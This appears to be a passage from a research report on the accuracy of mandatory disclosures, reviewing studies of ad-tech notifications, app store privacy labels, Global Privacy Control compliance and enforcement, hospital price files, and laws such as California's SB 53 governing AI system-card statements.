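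Vekaria, Nithyanand and Shafiq (2024), in *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Vulnerability Notifications in the Ad-Tech Supply Chain*, tested whether companies would fix the problem once somebody pointed it out. Their nine-month experiment covered about 1,700 publishers, 644 ad networks (including exchanges) and 635 advertisers, all connected in some way to pools that contained misinformation, piracy, phishing or similar sites. The researchers emailed the publishers first, then the networks, then the advertisers, with several weeks between rounds. In each round, a third of the companies received emails from university researchers and a third received emails in the name of Check My Ads, an activist group that publicly criticises advertising companies. The remaining third, the control group, received no email until the study ended.

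The researchers paired each company they emailed with a similar one from the control group and compared the changes in both. They counted a repair whenever the notified company did better than its match. Suppose a notified network and its match each start with 10 problem pools. The notified network would count as repaired if it fell to 8 while its match fell to 9, but also if it rose to 11 while its match rose to 12.

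| Company notified | What the researchers counted | Did better than its match | Average difference from match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Problem sites using its account numbers | 54.0% | 2.9 more |
| Ad network | Problem pools using numbers it had issued | 81.6% | 0.7 fewer |
| Ad network | Problem pools using numbers that other networks had issued to it | 76.9% | 3.2 more |
| Advertiser | Problem pools at the network that had placed its advertisement | 72.6% | 0.7 more |

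Vekaria and colleagues conclude that notification works, especially for ad networks. The evidence is good for the accounts that networks issue themselves, where 81.6% did better than their matches and the average improved, though by less than one pool. If the emails had no effect, about half of the companies would still have done better than their matches by chance, so the 54% for publishers is weak evidence of any effect.

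In the other three rows, the average notified company ended up worse off relative to its match. The 54% of publishers that improved had about 30 fewer problem sites each, so the others must have had roughly 42 more each to produce the overall average. A few very large pools could cause swings of that size. The repair rates therefore show that many networks responded, but they don't show that dark pooling fell substantially overall.

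The replies help explain why publishers found it harder to act. One small publisher deleted the suspicious lines but didn't know how to contact the networks or the other sites involved. Another wrote, "I've always just included whatever lines that [AdX] tell us to add." A network can change an account itself, but publishers and advertisers usually have to ask a network to do it.

One network told the researchers that their report was wrong and that its technical team had confirmed every site as legitimate. Within hours, it added a note to its sellers.json file that it no longer worked with the misinformation publisher.

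## App privacy labels: how often they are wrong, why, and who reads them

Apple and Google require developers to fill in a form about the data each app collects, and they publish the answers in their stores as a privacy label. The stores can refuse new versions of an app if its developer leaves the form blank, but they don't set out to verify the answers. Advertising buyers can compare a publisher's ads.txt file with the exchanges' own lists. Privacy labels have no equivalent check, so they provide evidence on how accurate compulsory disclosures are when nobody routinely compares them with another record.

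### What developers declare and who checks it

Apple has required a privacy label with every new app and update since December 2020. According to Apple's *App Store Connect Help*, a developer who selects "No, we do not collect data from this app" has no further questions to answer, and shoppers then see "Data Not Collected". Other developers choose from 32 kinds of data, such as device ID or precise location, and give one or more of six purposes for each. They also say whether they link the data to a person's identity and whether they use it for tracking, which mainly means combining it with other companies' data for advertising or passing it to a data broker.

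Suppose a developer makes a recipe app and earns money from advertisements. To display them, she adds an SDK, a package of ready-made code from an advertising company, which sends the phone's advertising ID back to that company. Her label needs an entry like this:

```
data item:          Device ID
purpose:            Third-Party Advertising
linked to the user: yes
used for tracking:  yes
```

She has to declare this even though another company wrote the code and receives the data. Apple's *App privacy details on the App Store* defines "collect" as sending data off the phone in a way that lets the developer or a partner access it for longer than it takes to answer the request. If the app used people's location only on the phone, to suggest what was in season nearby, she wouldn't have to declare it.

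Google made its version, the Data safety section, compulsory in July 2022. It covers 38 types of data in 14 categories, with separate lists for data the app collects and data it shares with other companies. Developers also state whether they encrypt data in transit and whether people can ask them to delete it. Google allows many exceptions. For example, a transfer doesn't count as sharing if the data goes to a service provider working for the developer, or if the user agreed to it after a prominent notice. Arkalakis, Diamantaris and colleagues point out in *Abandon All Hope Ye Who Enter Here* that an app can therefore send personal data to another company and still truthfully declare, under Google's definitions, that it shares nothing.

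Apple tells shoppers that it hasn't verified the labels. When it introduced them, it said that self-reporting had worked well for age ratings, according to Digital Trends. In May 2025, Google was telling developers that its review was "not designed to verify the accuracy and completeness" of their answers. Its more recent instructions say that Google reviews the form but can't determine how developers handle data, and that it may take enforcement action when it learns of a discrepancy. That can mean blocking an app's updates or removing the app from the store, according to *KeyDroid* (2025), a study of how Android apps store encryption keys. Apple can also reject or remove apps that break its rules.

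### Recording what apps send

The most direct way to test a label is to run the app, record what it sends and compare that with the label. In January 2021 Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at the Washington Post, did this for about two dozen iPhone apps and found more than a dozen labels that were misleading or false. Fowler hadn't chosen the apps at random, so his results can't be used to estimate how common such labels were.

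In *Lalaine*, Xiao, Li and colleagues automated the checking of privacy labels. Their software opened each app on an iPhone, pressed its buttons for three minutes, and recorded the traffic and which part of the app had requested each piece of data. A statistical model then inferred the purpose from the requesting part, the data's destination and other clues. The researchers tried 6,332 apps and fully tested 5,102, since the rest wouldn't run properly under these conditions. They found non-compliant labels on 3,423 of the fully tested apps, or 67%.

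They sorted the errors into three kinds. In the table's examples, the recipe app sends the device ID for both analytics and third-party advertising.

| Kind of error | What the recipe app's label might say about the device ID | Apps with at least one such error |
|---|---|---|
| Neglect: the label omits the data | Nothing | 3,281 |
| Contrary: the label gives a purpose that doesn't match and omits a real one | App functionality | 1,628 |
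| Inadequate: the label gives only some of the real purposes | Analytics | 677 |

Many apps had more than one kind of error. Developers most often left out diagnostic data, such as the screen size or operating system version, but they also often left out location. Most people would care more about their location, although a company can combine enough diagnostic details to recognise a phone.

The 67% is too high for the App Store as a whole, because Xiao and colleagues deliberately chose apps that were more likely to have problems. These apps either used Apple functions that return sensitive data or had labels that disagreed with their privacy policies. Of 400 apps the researchers tested from the group they had left out, only 9.75% had non-compliant labels. But the software missed some errors, partly because it couldn't log in to apps that required an account. When people explored 81 of the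 selected apps by hand, they found non-compliant labels on 64, and the software caught only about three quarters of those.

Xiao and colleagues didn't test whether apps link data to a user's identity, because companies usually do that on their own servers. For example, Apple's Contacts and News apps both collect a device identifier, but only the News label lists it as linked to the user, and nobody can check that difference by monitoring a phone.

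*AVP-Inspect* (2026), the newest traffic test of Apple's labels, covers 324 free apps for the Vision Pro headset. Researchers automated the headset's controls and spent up to 20 minutes on each app. They found 1,785 conflicts between what apps sent and what their labels said. In 658 of these, developers had stated on the label that they didn't collect the data, and in the other 1,127 they had left it out. Altogether 188 apps, or 58%, had a conflict with their label, their privacy policy or their privacy manifest, a machine-readable file that Apple introduced in 2024 and that developers include in the app. Another 77 apps sent no data during the test.

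Apple reproduced the findings, but some of the ten developers who replied to the researchers disputed them. One argued that a code recording which ad led to a download wasn't a device ID. Another asked what the researchers meant by "browsing" data. The count of 1,785 therefore depends partly on how the researchers sorted technical data into Apple's categories. Some of the errors were clear, though. Of the 84 apps with a manifest, 23 declared in it that they did no tracking but sent data to known tracking companies.

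To check Google's labels, Arkalakis and colleagues ran thousands of popular free Android apps for five minutes each. In September 2023, they found at least one discrepancy in 81% of the apps. They found undeclared data collection in 69% and undeclared data sharing in 44%.

The 69% isn't a good estimate of how many developers broke Google's rules. Google requires developers to declare data as collected only if it leaves the device, but the researchers counted data as collected whenever an app called a function that returned it. By this measure, an app that checked how hot the phone was without declaring "App info and performance" had a discrepancy, even if the reading never left the phone. The 44% for sharing is more reliable because the researchers looked at network traffic, but it still includes some transfers that Google exempts, such as those the user had agreed to. The researchers counted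 these because they think Google's exemptions are too generous.

### Comparing labels with privacy policies

Other researchers have compared labels with the prose privacy policies that developers also have to publish, which is faster than running apps and so allows much larger samples. *Honesty is the Best Policy* (Ali, Balash and colleagues, 2024) used language models to read the policies of 474,669 iPhone apps. Among the apps labelled "Data Not Collected", 97% had a policy indicating that they did collect data.

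Some of that 97% may be accurate labels, because the error may be in the privacy policy instead. For example, the maker of a calculator app might use a template policy, written to suit as many businesses as possible, which says that "we may collect your name, email address and location". If the app never contacts a server, its "Data Not Collected" label is right and the policy is wrong. A company may also have a single policy for its website and all its apps, which may list data that a particular app doesn't collect. Ali and colleagues suggest templates as one source of the discrepancies, along with confusion about Apple's definitions.

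Silva, Denipitiyage and colleagues (2026), in *PrivPRISM*, examined 7,770 popular Android games and found that 64.9% shared a privacy policy with other games. Twenty-one of the policies each covered more than 20 games. The researchers found discrepancies between label and policy in 53% of the games and in 61% of 1,711 other apps.

To see which document left out more, Silva and colleagues searched the games' code for places where it could request sensitive information, such as location or financial details. The policies mentioned 66.8% of these potential requests and the labels only 36.4%. An app may never run this code, and developers don't have to declare data that stays on the phone, so the labels aren't necessarily wrong to omit the other 63.6%. But the comparison suggests that the policies' vague wording doesn't explain the whole gap.

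Khatun and Bello (2026), in *Disclosure Divergence*, found a similar imbalance in 6,051 Android apps from August and September 2025. For each of Google's 14 data categories, they recorded whether the app's privacy policy and label each disclosed that the data was collected, and whether each disclosed that it was shared.

| Result of the comparison | Collection | Sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Label and policy agree | 66.9% | 68.9% |
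| Only the policy mentions the data | 23.7% | 26.0% |
| Only the label mentions the data | 9.5% | 5.0% |

*Enabling Multilingual Privacy Policy Audits* (2026) compares the privacy policies and privacy labels of 2,047 Spanish apps. Most of the agreement between the two came from categories of data that neither mentioned. After correcting for the agreement expected by chance, the score was 0.31 for data collection and 0.16 for data sharing, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Policies also tended to list more kinds of data than labels did.

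A privacy policy and a label can both be right and still disagree. If the recipe app's developer pays a firm to store her customers' email addresses, her policy should mention the firm, but Google's exemption for service providers means she doesn't have to list the addresses as shared on the label. Khatun and Bello acknowledge that this may explain part of the gap. They also treated vague statements such as "we may share your information" as covering everything the app collected, although they say the imbalance remained under other assumptions.

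The finding that over 90% of apps had at least one inconsistency is less informative than it looks, because a language model extracted the statements from the policies and sometimes misread them. If it got one category in 20 wrong, about half of all apps would show at least one inconsistency among the 14 categories, even if every label matched its policy.

Comparing an app's label with its privacy policy also can't detect data that both omit. In the Lalaine test, 3,281 iPhone apps had labels that left out data, and 2,346 of those labels were consistent with the privacy policy.

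### Missing labels and whether accuracy has improved

In the first years, many apps had no label. Li, Cranor and colleagues took weekly snapshots of the 1.4 million apps in the US App Store from April to November 2021. In the last snapshot, 51.6% still had no label. Apple required one only when a developer submitted a new app or an update, and just 2.7% of the older apps had added a label without also updating the app. Few developers, evidently, saw a reason to complete the form unless they had to.

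Google set a deadline for all apps to have a privacy label, and many developers ignored it. Khandelwal, Nayak and colleagues (2023), in *Unpacking Privacy Labels*, crawled Google's store repeatedly between June 2022 and May 2023. Ten months after the deadline, 46.8% of the 1.1 million apps with at least 1,000 downloads had a label. Coverage rose steadily with the number of downloads, from 39% for the least popular of these apps to 100% for the most popular. About a year later, coverage had increased significantly but was still far from complete, according to *KeyDroid*.

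About 40% of developers updated their labels at least once during the year that Khandelwal and colleagues studied. The labels of some 44,000 apps changed from reporting data collection to reporting none, while about 45,000 changed the other way. Another 67,000 apps lost their labels. Some of these developers may have changed their apps and others may have corrected mistakes, so the number of updates doesn't show whether the labels became more accurate.

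The best evidence on how label accuracy changes over time is from Arkalakis and colleagues, because they tested the same group of apps several times. The share of apps with a discrepancy was 80.9% in March 2023, 80.7% in June and 81.5% in September. Between March and June, 81 apps with discrepancies became fully compliant, and 72 compliant apps developed discrepancies.

Nobody appears to have repeated that test on a large sample of phone apps since 2023. The studies from 2026 used other methods, so their percentages can't establish a trend. But they show that disagreements between labels and policies were still very common in late 2025, three years after Google's deadline, and that undeclared data was common on Apple's newest type of device. There is no sign of substantial improvement. This supports Cranor's concern that disclosures become unreliable when companies must publish them but nobody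 checks their contents.

### Why developers get the labels wrong

SDKs are the most common source of undeclared data. In the Lalaine test, 97% of the data that games left off their labels went to other companies, with Google's and Facebook's servers among the most frequent destinations. Arkalakis and colleagues traced 59% of the discrepancies they found to SDKs and other third-party code. The recipe app's developer can see that it shows ads, but she may not know what the SDK sends unless she records the traffic.

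A developer who looks to an SDK's maker for help with the label will often get bad advice. Xiao and colleagues found that 18 of the 30 most popular SDKs in their data came with guidance on filling in Apple's label. They compared this guidance with what the SDKs collected and found that 11 of the guides were incorrect, incomplete or vague. The analytics SDK Flurry collected precise location by default, but its guide didn't advise developers to declare location. The researchers found 76 non-compliant apps in which this had happened, and their developers could have published a false label even if they followed the guide exactly.

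The stores' definitions cause other errors. Apple gave developers only examples of what some categories include. In February 2021, two months after the labels became compulsory, it expanded its explanations of emails, text messages and gameplay content, according to MacRumors' *Apple Offers Developers Clarification on Some App Privacy Data Reporting Requirements* (2021). Xiao and colleagues found 376 apps whose developers may not have realised that one of Apple's own identifiers counted as a device ID. They also found 140 apps that had declared precise location as approximate. Google's form has similar problems. One company told Khandelwal and colleagues that its label was missing information because an administrator hadn't understood the word "ephemerally".

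Some app owners never see the privacy label form. Small businesses often pay a service that generates an app from a template and submits it to the store. In an earlier version of their study, Xiao and colleagues identified nine such services behind 133 non-compliant apps. All 15 of the non-compliant apps from one service, Appy Pie, had the label "Data Not Collected". One of these apps, for a beauty treatment business, sent customers' approximate location to another server.

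Google's review process also introduces errors. Khandelwal and colleagues emailed the developers of thousands of apps with odd or recently changed labels, and received 889 usable replies. Several developers said they submitted different answers until Google accepted one. One declared data that the app didn't collect, because "other than that Google would not publish my app". Another noticed that Google looked for undeclared data but not for excessive declarations, and concluded that "it is safe to declare all possible data collected".

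More than 3,500 Android apps listed at least six of the seven possible purposes for every type of data they collected. Listing so many purposes protects developers from accusations of hiding something, but it makes the labels useless for comparing apps. Publishers have a similar incentive to add unnecessary lines to their ads.txt files.

The small amount of over-reporting on Apple's and Google's labels gets less attention than the omissions and is harder to measure. In *Do Android App Developers Accurately Report Collection of Privacy-Related Data?* (2024), researchers read 70 of Google's labels by hand and classified 11% as over-reporting and 13% as under-reporting, based on how much each label declared. Signal, a messaging app known for collecting very little, was classified as under-reporting because it listed only one type of data, but its label may well be correct.

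### Mistakes and deceit

Most of the evidence is consistent with ignorance or carelessness. One developer told Khandelwal and colleagues that the app collected only anonymous analytics through a Google SDK, and added, "Hence, we chose that we do not collect data." A developer trying to conceal the practice would be unlikely to describe it to researchers. The labels also often contradict themselves in ways that help nobody. For example, 40% of the Android apps with labels declared that they encrypted data in transit but didn't collect or share any. A few developers explained that they might collect data in future and would encrypt it if they did.

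Third-party code doesn't explain all the discrepancies. Arkalakis and colleagues traced 41% of them to the apps' own code, whose behaviour the developers should know. Like their overall results, this figure may include data that never left the phone.

Errors about purpose are more suspicious. Xiao and colleagues found 347 apps whose developers had labeled data as being for "app functionality" when it was for advertising. People are generally more willing to share data for the first purpose, so the error benefits the developer. But a developer who thinks of advertisements as one of the app's functions could also easily make this mistake.

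The clearest signs of evasion involve web browsers. Apple requires developers to declare data they collect on web pages inside an app, but not data from the open web. When launched, the app of Banco ABC Brasil, a Brazilian bank, opened a page in the phone's browser and put the user's exact coordinates in the web address. The page then sent the location to nine other domains, including some owned by LinkedIn and Google. The bank's label didn't mention location. Xiao and colleagues found 169 apps that passed sensitive data through the browser and described this as exploiting Apple's rule. But an ordinary link to a website can have the same effect, and researchers can't tell from the traffic why a developer chose that design.

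The proportion of false labels that are deliberate is unknown, and asking developers is unlikely to reveal it, since those with something to hide have little reason to reply. The *AVP-Inspect* researchers contacted the developers of 119 apps and heard from ten. Four had relied on the SDK makers' descriptions of their own products, and two agreed to improve their disclosures. Whether a false label is deliberate makes little difference to someone choosing an app, but it affects which remedy will work, because the threat of a fine does little to change the behavior of a developer who doesn't know that her label is wrong.

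Some checks are already technically possible. Google's Checks service examines an app's permissions and network traffic and shows developers where these contradict the form. The stores could run similar tests on every app before publishing it. They would still have to rely on the developer's account of what happens to data on the company's servers.

### Who reads the labels

For *How Usable Are iOS App Privacy Labels?* (2022), Zhang, Feng and colleagues interviewed 24 iPhone users in early 2022, more than a year after the labels appeared. Most had never noticed the labels. They usually opened the App Store already knowing which app they wanted, and many didn't scroll far enough to reach the label. Privacy was rarely a reason for choosing an app, although some people had later deleted apps over privacy concerns.

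The interviewers then had everyone read the labels of two food-ordering apps, Chipotle and DoorDash. All 24 misunderstood or were confused by at least one term. Some thought "tracking" meant following their physical location. Most couldn't explain the difference between "data used to track you" and "data linked to you". Chipotle's label listed names and contact details under "data not linked to you", which several people found absurd, and one said, "Now I feel like you're lying to me." Only a few noticed the link to Apple's definitions, and fewer opened it.

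A majority wrongly believed that Apple had reviewed or verified the information. Apple's disclaimer was at the top of the label, but people reasoned that a company with such tight control over its store wouldn't allow false statements in it. For some readers, an inaccurate label is therefore worse than no label, since their trust in Apple may lead them to trust the app.

Google's label shows broad categories, and readers have to tap on each one to see the details. In 2024 Lin, Cranor and colleagues reported on interviews with 12 Android users and 12 iPhone users. Most people missed important information because they didn't open these menus. Some were also surprised that Google's definitions excluded certain kinds of collection.

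Most of the people Zhang and colleagues interviewed found the labels useful once they had seen them, and said they would look at them in future. A few deleted apps during the interview or planned to do so afterwards. These were reactions to an hour-long conversation about privacy, so they are weak evidence of what people do alone. In earlier laboratory experiments, shoppers also responded to privacy ratings in search results, and people choosing apps took a prototype label into account. But when other researchers placed a prototype label in an app store as an image, users rarely noticed it.

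The economists Bo Bian, Xinchen Ma and Huan Tang found some evidence of a larger effect on the market. They compared iPhone apps with their Android versions, which had no labels at the time. After an iPhone app received its label, its weekly downloads fell by an average of 14% relative to the Android version. The fall was larger for apps that collected more data and for those with close substitutes, as one would expect if some people were reading the labels. Such a large effect is hard to reconcile with interviews in which most people had never noticed the labels. Apple also restricted tracking in April 2021, which made it harder to advertise iPhone apps to likely customers and may account for part of the fall.

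Software can read the labels too. Google's *App metadata bundles for data safety* describes a structured file that gives Android devices a developer's data safety answers. Phones with Android 14 or later can notify people when an app changes how it shares their location, but these notices depend on the developer's answers being accurate.

No study seems to have compared how much shoppers and professionals use the labels, but professional use is easier to find. Researchers have collected millions of labels, journalists have used them to compare apps and expose false claims, and members of the US Congress wrote to Apple's chief executive asking the company to improve the labels and check their accuracy. However, much of this attention is to the labels' faults and doesn't depend on anyone trusting the labels.

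*KeyDroid* is an exception. It used Google's labels to identify apps that handle sensitive data, in order to study whether they protect their encryption keys properly. The paper acknowledges that developers sometimes report inaccurately. An app that collects medical records but declares nothing would have been in its "benign" group.

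## What legal penalties change

We can't tell from P3P or app privacy labels whether Kochar and colleagues are right to blame weak enforcement. No regulator penalised a false P3P policy, and app stores mostly enforce the label rules themselves. Better evidence comes from two browser signals that have nearly the same meaning but different legal force, and from the price files that US hospitals must publish or face fines.

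### Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control

Do Not Track added the line "DNT: 1" to each request a browser sent, so visitors could ask a website not to track them. Global Privacy Control (GPC) adds "Sec-GPC: 1", so visitors can tell a website not to sell their data or share it for targeted advertising.

Most major browsers offered Do Not Track, a signal dating from 2009, but it had almost no effect, according to *Can the GPC standard eliminate consent banners in the EU?* (Zimmeck, Pandit and colleagues, 2026). The standard let companies decide what "tracking" meant, and no law required them to respect the signal. Advertisers also objected when Microsoft turned it on by default in Internet Explorer, because the setting then no longer showed what the user had chosen. Browser makers have since been removing Do Not Track.

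In 2013, California passed a law requiring websites that track people to disclose how they respond to the Do Not Track signal (Zimmeck, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026, *An Overview of the History, Laws, and Technology Behind Opt-out Preference Signals*). A website could therefore comply by truthfully stating in its privacy policy that it ignored the signal, and continue tracking people.

GPC has stronger legal backing. California's rules require a business that receives the signal to treat it as a valid request to opt out, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026). California has required this since January 2021, Colorado since July 2024 and Connecticut since January 2025. At least a dozen states now have a similar rule, according to the agency, and Louisiana will follow in 2027 and Vermont in 2028.

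The first penalty came in August 2022, when the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million. California's attorney general alleged that Sephora let other companies collect data about its shoppers in return for advertising and analytics services, which counts as a sale under state law. The case involved a false disclosure as well as an ignored request, because Sephora told customers on its website that it did not sell personal information and also ignored GPC.

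Nearly three years passed before the next case on the list that California officials presented in August 2026. Cases have been more frequent since then.

| Date | Company | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Sephora | $1.2 million |
| July 2025 | Healthline | $1.55 million |
| September 2025 | Tractor Supply | $1.35 million |
| February 2026 | Disney | $2.75 million |
| March 2026 | PlayOn Sports | $1.1 million |
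| November 2026 | Polaris | $910,986 |
| November 2026 | Hertz | $1.55 million |

Several of these payments also covered other violations. Polaris's "Decline All" button, for example, still triggered a Meta tracker (De La Torre 2026, *CalPrivacy’s Polaris Enforcement*). The same investigation led to Minnesota's first case under its own privacy law.

The newest orders from CalPrivacy, California's privacy agency, also require companies to take specific steps. According to *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026), Hertz must test every quarter whether its opt-outs work on different browsers and phones. On the same day, the agency ordered the clothing retailer Filson to stop passing data from people's devices to advertising companies within 30 days, and not to resume until it can certify that it complies. Filson's fine was only $217,987 because the company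 had shown that it couldn't pay millions.

### How many websites obey

Researchers measure compliance by visiting a website with GPC switched on and reading the codes the site uses to tell advertisers whether the visitor has opted out. In one older code, "1YNN" means the visitor has not opted out. If the site respects the signal, the code changes to "1YYN".

| Date | Sites measured | Sites that registered the opt-out |
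|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Sites with a "Do Not Sell My Personal Information" link | 12% |
| December 2023 | Sites that sold or shared data and used at least one of four codes | 44% |
| April 2024 | The same | 45% |
| August 2025 | Popular sites that used the older advertising code | 46.6% |
| August 2025 | Popular sites that used its replacement | 47.2% |

The 2023 and 2024 figures come from *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time* (Hausladen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which also cites the 2022 figure from an earlier study. The 2025 figures come from *One String to Rule Them All* (Aziz and Wilson, 2026).

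The jump from 12% to 44% followed the Sephora settlement, which is consistent with penalties working. But the two studies chose their websites differently, and California's law changed in between. From January 2023, a company that honoured automatic signals no longer needed the "Do Not Sell" link on its home page, which gave companies a reason to comply besides avoiding fines. Many sites also rely on consent software to handle the signals. Aziz and Wilson found one supplier, OneTrust, on 17.8% of the sites they crawled, so a single OneTrust update could change the results for many sites at once.

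After 2023 the improvement is much harder to see. The older code gave about the same result in 2025 as Hausladen and colleagues had found with their four codes. Compliance through the replacement code rose from 15% in April 2024 to 47.2%, but websites had only begun to adopt that code in large numbers in early 2024, and some of the rise probably came from software starting to work properly. Only the Sephora and Healthline settlements came before the August 2025 crawl. No one has yet measured whether the cases since then have changed anything.

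A comparison with websites not covered by the law would help, but a clean one is hard to find. Hausladen and colleagues point to evidence that California's rules also affect how websites treat people in states with weaker laws or none.

A website that registers an opt-out may also not act on it. Aziz and Wilson counted tracking pixels, invisible images that notify another company of a visit, with and without an opt-out. Depending on the opt-out method, 57–64% of the websites loaded fewer pixels, but only 5–7% stopped loading them altogether. Some of the remaining tracking may be legal, because California lets websites keep sending data to companies whose contracts forbid them from using it for their own purposes. Those contracts are private, so researchers can't tell which trackers they cover.

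The results of a March 2026 audit by the privacy firm webXray look worse. PPC Land's *Audit finds Google, Meta and Microsoft set ad cookies* reports that 55% of more than 7,000 popular sites set advertising cookies despite the opt-out signal. But webXray sells its tool to lawyers who bring privacy cases, according to Pixel Envy's *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured*. California's law also doesn't forbid setting a cookie. The 55% is therefore a poor estimate of how many sites broke the law.

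GPC has clearly achieved more than Do Not Track, in large part because the law threatened fines and also settled what the signal means, which the Do Not Track standard never did. Yet after almost six years of legal force, about half of the websites that researchers can measure still don't register the request. Compliance is also poor in Europe, where websites must obtain consent before they set tracking cookies. Studies that Aziz and Wilson cite found that 40–92% of sites set them before obtaining it.

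The pressure on websites will probably grow. From 1 January 2027, California's Opt Me Out Act requires browsers to offer an opt-out signal. In a survey for *Usability and Enforceability of Global Privacy Control*, 94% of participants said they would turn GPC on. Many more people may then send the signal, which would make it easier to detect websites that ignore it, but more expensive for websites to obey it. CalPrivacy (2026) also proposed rules on 4 December that would expressly name GPC and require websites to act on it before loading trackers used to sell or share data. Consent software now often loads after some of the trackers, which may already have sent the data by then.

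### How far the comparison carries

GPC is a request from a user, whereas a system card is a company's statement about itself. An investigator can send the request from an ordinary browser and see which trackers load. No equally simple test can verify an AI company's claim that its model failed to help testers plan a biological attack. Experience with GPC is therefore a better guide to claims about behaviour outsiders can observe than to claims about a company's internal work.

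GPC includes a machine-readable disclosure, a small file called gpc.json that a website can post at a fixed address to state that it honours the signal. Anyone can test the statement by visiting the site with GPC switched on, so a regulator who wanted to punish false statements could find them easily.

A signal can have some effect without legal penalties. Since 1994, websites have used robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages to avoid, and following it has always been voluntary. *The Liabilities of Robots.txt* (Chang and He, 2025) reports that Google and Bing built it into their crawlers, while smaller or malicious crawlers often ignore it. Search engines and websites both gained, because a site that let Google in received visitors. An AI company that collects text for training may send websites no visitors, so it has less to lose if they shut it out.

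*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) found that crawlers were less likely to obey stricter robots.txt instructions and that AI search crawlers rarely checked the file. It's unclear whether ignoring robots.txt is illegal. Chang and He argue that a crawler's operator can accept a binding contract by reading the file and then taking the pages, but they acknowledge that courts would have to confirm this.

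### Hospital price files

US hospitals provide a closer comparison with system cards, because the law requires them to publish facts about themselves in a form that software can read. Since January 2021, each hospital has had to post a file with its prices for every item and service, including the rates it has negotiated with each insurer. One entry, with an invented insurer and price, might contain:

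```
description:        MRI scan of the brain, without contrast
code:               70551
setting:            outpatient
payer:              Example Insurance
negotiated_dollar:  900
```

Hospitals had reason to resist publishing their prices, because an insurer that pays $900 for a scan can see that a rival pays $700 and ask for the same price. The original penalty was at most $300 a day, or $109,500 a year, which is little for a large hospital. In 2022 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that enforces the rule, raised the maximum to $5,500 a day for the biggest hospitals, about $2 million a year. That June it issued its first fines, charging two Northside hospitals in Georgia a total of about $1.1 million.

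Seshamani and Jacobs (2023), two CMS officials, report in *Hospital Price Transparency* that the share of sampled hospitals with a price file that met the agency's criteria rose from 30% in 2021 to 82% in late 2022. Higher penalties probably contributed, but hospitals had also had more time to prepare the files, and CMS had sent many warnings. CMS rarely imposed fines and had fined fewer than 20 hospitals by the end of 2024.

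A stricter audit by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services, *Not All Selected Hospitals Complied With the Hospital Price Transparency Rule* (2024), found more problems. Of the 100 hospitals examined, 37 broke at least one requirement, and 34 of those had problems with the machine-readable file. The inspector general estimated that 46% of the 5,879 hospitals covered by the rule didn't comply.

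These checks mostly test whether hospitals published the required information, and reveal little about whether the prices were right. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Health Care Transparency* (2024) that CMS had not established whether the data were accurate and complete enough to use, and recommended that it do so.

One small study did test posted prices. For *Comparison of Hospital Online Price and Telephone Price for Shoppable Services*, Thomas, Flaherty and colleagues (2023) telephoned 60 hospitals and asked what a patient paying cash would owe for a brain MRI or a birth. The quotes often differed widely from the hospitals' posted online prices. The posted prices weren't necessarily false, since the person on the telephone may have been wrong, but a patient couldn't rely on them.

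At first the rule required a machine-readable file but let each hospital choose the layout, so software had to handle thousands of different designs. From July 2024, CMS required hospitals to use a standard template and supplied a tool that checks files against it. PatientRightsAdvocate.org, a campaign group that reads the rule more strictly than the government does, reviewed 2,000 hospitals before and after the change. The share it judged fully compliant fell from 34.5% in February 2024 to 21.1% that November. The fall probably reflects the template requirement, since a file that passed under the old rule could fail under the new one. It is evidence that hospitals were slow to adopt the template, but it doesn't show that their prices became less accurate.

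Since July 2024, each hospital's price file has had to include a statement that, to the best of the hospital's knowledge, its contents are true, accurate and complete. In 2026, CMS replaced this statement with a stronger, formal attestation and required the hospital to name a senior official responsible for it, with enforcement from April. A named executive has a personal reason to ask how staff produced the figures. There seems to be no before-and-after study of whether either change made the prices more accurate.

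A counterpart record could help answer that question. Since July 2022, most US health insurers have also had to publish the rates they pay. If a hospital's file lists $900 for the scan and the insurer's lists $700, at least one is wrong or out of date, or they describe the price differently. As with ads.txt and sellers.json, the comparison can reveal a disagreement but not which record is right.

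### The law on AI disclosures

AI companies already face penalties for some false statements. The most specific law is California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

These large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Before they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarizes their risk assessments and describes outside evaluators' role. The law expressly allows companies to put this information in a system card and sets no schema for it, so a 210-page PDF can comply.

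SB 53 penalises a large developer that fails to publish a required document, fails to report a serious safety incident or breaks its own framework. It also penalises materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether the developer follows its framework, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can seek them.

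SB 53's ban on false statements mainly covers catastrophic risk. If Anthropic knowingly understated how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the attorney general could seek a penalty. If it inflated the 49.1% score on FrontierCode, the ban probably wouldn't apply, because a coding score isn't usually a statement about catastrophic risk. Companies can also be penalized for breaking their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less.

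The European Union's AI Act relies more on documents that the public doesn't see. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on their models, and publish a summary of their training data. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers that break these duties or respond to its requests for documents with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

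Providers of AI systems for high-risk uses, such as hiring and education, have separate duties. They will have to prepare detailed technical documentation, but the EU has postponed the start to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Many will also have to register their systems in an EU database, and under the Act the public entries should be machine-readable. This comes closest to a legal requirement for structured AI disclosure, but the entries cover basic facts such as the provider's name and the system's purpose, not the test results and risk findings that make up most of a system card.

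In the United States, the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in any industry. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency had demanded information from Anthropic and OpenAI about possible consumer protection violations. The FTC reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The investigation hasn't established that either company broke the law.

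| Law | What it can punish in a disclosure | Machine-readable format |
|---|---|---|
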